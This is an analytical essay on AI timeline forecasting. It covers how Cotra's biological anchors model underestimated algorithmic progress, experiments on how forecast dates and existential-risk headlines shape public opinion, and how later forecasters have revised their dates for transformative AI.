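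The result is still odd, because somebody who believes that AI will replace workers in 2060 has little reason to worry about the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suspected that people found 2060 more credible than a claim that they would lose their jobs almost immediately, but they did not test this. If they are right, the effect of a date depends on when people hear it. Someone who looked around an ordinary office in 2024 could dismiss 2026, but might find 2030 believable after two more years of progress in AI.

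Chance is another possibility, since Menon and Zhang compared several groups on several questions. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, or about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The results make it unlikely that dates have a large effect, but the experiment could have missed a shift of two or three points.

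Menon and Zhang started from construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think in general terms about events distant in time and in concrete detail about near ones. A near danger should therefore feel more pressing, but their experiment did not support this prediction. In the abstract, they connect the result to earlier research in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

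The texts gave a single year for a wave of job losses, so they were closer to newspaper and World Economic Forum retellings of the forecast than to Cotra's own version.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Some critics object that warnings of a future AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited through a website that pays study participants.

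Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the New York Times. One group read only about existential threats, one about immediate harms and one about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

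The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or six to seven per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

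The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential threats distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Whichever headlines they read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

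That last finding is not necessarily a rejection of forecasts like Cotra's, because Hoes and Gilardi asked about the next ten years, and someone who accepted the 2020 model would also have thought an AI catastrophe in that period fairly unlikely. The headlines gave people reasons to fear AI but no timeline, so the experiments cannot show how a date would have affected people's responses.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that existential risk did worst because people avoid thinking about death, see no connection between a story of extinction and their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth.

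People's difficulty with exponential growth also affects Cotra's argument, which depends on trends that compound. If a training run becomes 1.7 times more affordable every year, it is about 200 times more affordable after ten years. Somebody who adds the first year's gain ten times over will expect it to be only eight times more affordable, and will think that a run costing more than all the wealth in the world can never be affordable. Karnofsky's readers could follow the trends in a post with charts, but a headline has no room for charts.

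Longer exposure can change minds much more, at least among people who choose it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk, which included a conversation presenting both sides. The median respondent's estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if developers pursued it unimpeded, was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

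The audience was already unusually worried, and there was no comparison group. People may also have given higher numbers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker, and nobody checked whether they still held the same view a month later.

Even so, the change was large enough that the forecast plausibly affected people differently depending on how they encountered it. People who listened to Cotra's hour with Docker or worked through Alexander's essay had an experience similar to the Harvard evening. Roose's column probably had far more readers, but it gave them two percentages and a year, which is closer to the short texts that Menon and Zhang used.

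## How the argument changed when the date looked too late

By early 2026, few people who followed AI closely still put their median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. In his February review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander wrote that current estimates ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he judged Cotra's headline date about twenty years too late. Transformative AI had not been built, so he could only compare her date with current opinion, but he could check the trends she projected against five years of data.

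### The input that went wrong

Alexander drew on a 2025 report by John Crox, who compared Davidson's version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Most of the results also apply to Cotra's version. Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but they left out the length of training runs, which companies have since extended. They also badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that better methods would make each FLOP go about 1.3 times further every year, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.0. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to less than a fourfold gain, and Epoch AI's rate to a 243-fold gain.

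The two forecasters predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 3.6, but for growth in actual computation alone. Multiplying that by the 3.0 gain from better methods gives 10.7, apart from rounding. The forecasters' 3.6 already includes better methods, so it implies that actual computation would grow only about 2.8 times a year.

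Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which turned out to be a poor guide. Later research found that the apparent pace of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The study measured progress on an easy task, matching a 2012 image classifier, where researchers had already found most of the simple efficiency gains. The most advanced AI still had plenty of room for improvement, so Cotra adjusted the study's figure in the wrong direction when she assumed slower progress.

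Others besides Epoch AI have also estimated a higher rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post about language models, quotes three estimates, all far above 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guesses at a fourfold gain each year, and Gundlach and colleagues infer a threefold gain from falling prices. Because Amodei's figure is a guess and the one from Gundlach and colleagues depends on what companies charge, the three estimates agree less firmly than they appear to.

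### Twelve factors of ten

Alexander describes the forecast as requiring effective compute to grow by twelve factors of ten. That would take it from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, a little above the median for the heavily weighted medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the increase takes 12 / log10(g) years, which is about 21.6 years when g is 3.6 and 11.7 years when g is 10.7.

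| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years to cross | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson forecast | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured computing, forecast algorithms | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Forecast computing, measured algorithms | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| As measured | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The correction to algorithms alone accounts for nine of the ten years. The last row assumes that growth continues at the measured rate until 2032. If growth slowed to 3.6 times a year from 2030, the crossing would come only about a year later.

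The first row gives 2042, ten years before the median of Cotra's own model, because growth in her model slows as budgets near the spending ceiling and algorithms approach their limit. By 2050, on her trends, a developer could spend about $500 billion at 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar, using methods a thousand times better than those of 2020. That is 2 × 10^35 effective FLOP, just over twelve factors of ten above GPT-3, or average growth of about 2.6 times a year over thirty years.

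Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a thousandfold improvement in total, which algorithms would reach in a little over six years at 3.0 times a year, around 2026. Under that limit, the other nine factors of ten would have had to come from computing, which takes sixteen years at 3.6 times a year and puts the crossing at about 2036. Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's views, but that is true only if one raises the limit as well as the rate.

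Crox reran Davidson's model and got AGI in about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth rates, but they account for only about half of it. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The growth rates are measured, but the 2.5% is an informed guess, and somebody who rejects it gets a date in the mid-2030s.

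The biology turned out to matter less than most critics had expected. Alexander reports that the model's dates barely move if one discards every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. Faster growth also reduces the effect of any error in the compute requirement. A thousandfold error shifts the date by about thirteen years on Cotra's trends, but by only three if growth is 10.7-fold a year.

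One objection to the anchors gets stronger under the corrected rates. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objected to how Cotra estimated the gap between 2020 machine learning and the brain. She had compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, but Cotra treated the result as the state of algorithms in 2020 and counted progress from there. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, starting the count ten years off produces a 14-fold error. If they improve 3.0-fold a year, the error is 59,000-fold, which shifts the forecast date by four or five years. Alexander asked whether everybody had missed this.

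### The charge of social pressure

Alexander concluded that getting one input wrong can ruin a whole project. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten proposed instead that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion beforehand. The reader suggested that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deceit.

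The reader cited Cotra's 2022 update as evidence. Cotra had written that it came largely from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", and not from events. The reader saw no clear reason why more thought should have moved her in the same direction as the opinions around her, but conceded that she published the update before ChatGPT came out and before the biggest shift in opinion.

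Alexander answered that he had considered the idea and come to believe it less. He argued that Cotra had little freedom to choose another rate of algorithmic progress, because only one study of the subject existed, and that her other inputs were more or less right. She had rounded the rate down, and said so, but rounding it up would still have produced a date far too late. The arithmetic mostly supports him. Hernandez and Brown's figure, a halving every sixteen months, is a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Using 1.7 instead of 1.3 in the sum above shortens the crossing from 22 years to 18, which is still six years longer than the measured rates give.

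He understated the evidence Cotra had. Her report mentions a 2013 study by Katja Grace that Cotra chose not to examine closely. According to Christiano's summary, that study pointed to a similar or slower pace. Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress on some newer kinds of network, so someone determined to justify a higher rate could have found some support for it.

The reader replied that inputs other than algorithmic progress could also have moved the date. Cotra's update listed about five changes that brought it forward, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the 2020 model could therefore have given an earlier year, as some of Karnofsky's acquaintances had already found.

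The model left room for social pressure to affect its forecast, but nobody has shown that it did. The 2022 update moved the date earlier, but this is poor evidence of social pressure, because honest reflection would have done the same if the 2020 date really was too late. The reader admitted that the hypothesis is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify", but still thought it fair to raise about work done at a large funder. Another commenter had repeatedly found that guessing at forecasters' motives, instead of looking at their statements and track records, was easy to justify but misleading.

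### The year 2036, seen from 2026

Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he could sympathise with any probability from 10% to 50% for transformative AI by 2036. That date is still ten years away, but several forecasters have since published probabilities that readers can compare with his.

Alexander gave his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his, along with those of Kokotajlo and of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. The most recent dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) moved the group's dates much earlier.

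| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI automates all remote work | 50% by 2045 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | About 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030, 76% by January 2037 |
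| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Erdil's and Ord's estimates are below Karnofsky's upper bound of 50% for 2036. Alexander's is a little above it, and the estimates in the last two rows are far above it. Karnofsky's lower bound of 10% has held up better than his upper bound.

Karnofsky forecast a transformation of the world, while these forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do. Alexander thinks it more likely than not that several years would separate the two, and gives even odds that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. By that standard, his numbers put an economic transformation after 2036. Cotra told Docker that her definition leaves out much of this delay. Alexander also says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so his row is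 not independent of its earlier forecasts.

AI capabilities have improved faster than even Cotra expected. METR, the research group where she now works, evaluates AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of software task they complete about half the time, measured in hours of an expert's work. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting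 harder to measure.

That last point bears on Karnofsky's argument, which depended on AI that does research. METR has estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will have AI researchers that it would rather keep than all its human ones. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

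In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded that July, Wiblin gave reasons not to read too much into the time horizons. Software is the work AI does best, partly because a computer can check the results automatically and developers can train AI on them. METR also compares the AI with people who are new to the code, whereas a company would use somebody who knows it well. Of the tasks that a system completes half the time on average, it fails about a third on every attempt, so a company could not simply let it retry until it succeeded. Wiblin also noted that AI managers still had trouble running a café or a shop.

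### From "this century" to "this decade"

Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner on how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in ten to twenty years, and people with long ones expected no sign of it for thirty years, if it came this century at all. Now a short timeline is a few years, and many sceptics expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five.

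Public arguments have changed with it. Karnofsky had to persuade readers that transformative AI this century was not absurd. In 2025, 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Todd's case for AGI by about 2030. Like Cotra, Todd relies on growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms. Training compute grows about fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. By 2028 that would produce a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

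Todd based his date on how long investment and research effort can keep growing, rather than on the computation in a brain. He argued that they cannot grow at the current pace much beyond 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress probably slows. This makes his forecast easier to test than Cotra's. It also makes the forecast awkward for anyone who uses it to create urgency, because if 2030 passes without AGI, the same argument implies that the wait may be long.

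Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects computing, investment, data and energy to the end of the decade and considers what follows for software, mathematics, biology and weather forecasting. *AI 2027* describes how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read it.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces its method from Moravec through Cotra's 2020 report to Davidson and a later Epoch AI model. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute, but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much is needed. It first used METR's time horizons instead, to forecast when AI would become so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to that point, or whether any did. In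 August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, how much AI already speeds up engineers at leading companies and how much revenue those companies earn. All three measures are based on data about AI, so forecasters can update them every few months.

Forecast dates move often. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little, and the November update brought the jump to 2027. Wiblin began 2026 by explaining on video why timelines had been getting longer, but the mood had reversed by the time he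 published it, and he called it perhaps the "worst-timed thing" he had ever put out.

Swings like these, such as a median moving from 2050 to 2040, don't undermine an argument about the century, but they do undermine one about the decade. Ord worries about what happens when a named year passes uneventfully, since most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining. By the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*, that year was no longer Kokotajlo's median and served as an illustrative early scenario, but many outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to write off the whole field when 2027 ends.

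### What the miss is evidence for

Some readers will conclude that nobody should trust such forecasts. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median because it underestimated algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least. In her interview with Filan, she had tried setting that progress to zero, which moved the estimate further in the wrong direction. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified the problem in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He called the model overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. By December 2023 his own median was 2030 or earlier.

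Her successors have not solved this problem. Less than three months before the November update, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Forecasters who are that surprised by what happens within three months should not make precise predictions about the next decade.

Alexander concluded instead that people who took comfort from the flawed forecast were wrong, as were those who had dismissed it as hype, because the flaw had made its date too late. He calls taking comfort from a flawed forecast the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

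That reply is a reason not to be complacent, but it does not show that the next wrong forecast will also be too late. Moravec's 2010 was too early, and so was the pace in *AI 2027*. Cotra's date looks too late, the superforecasters' inputs would have made it later still, and the August 2026 model was too slow. Because forecasts have missed in both directions, it is more sensible to widen the range of dates than to move it earlier.

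The miss is a good reason not to plan around any single year that such a model produces, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. Ord compares a minister who picks whichever timeline is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He also applies the point to long projects such as books. After *The Precipice* came out in 2020, he thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book started today would probably still be in time.
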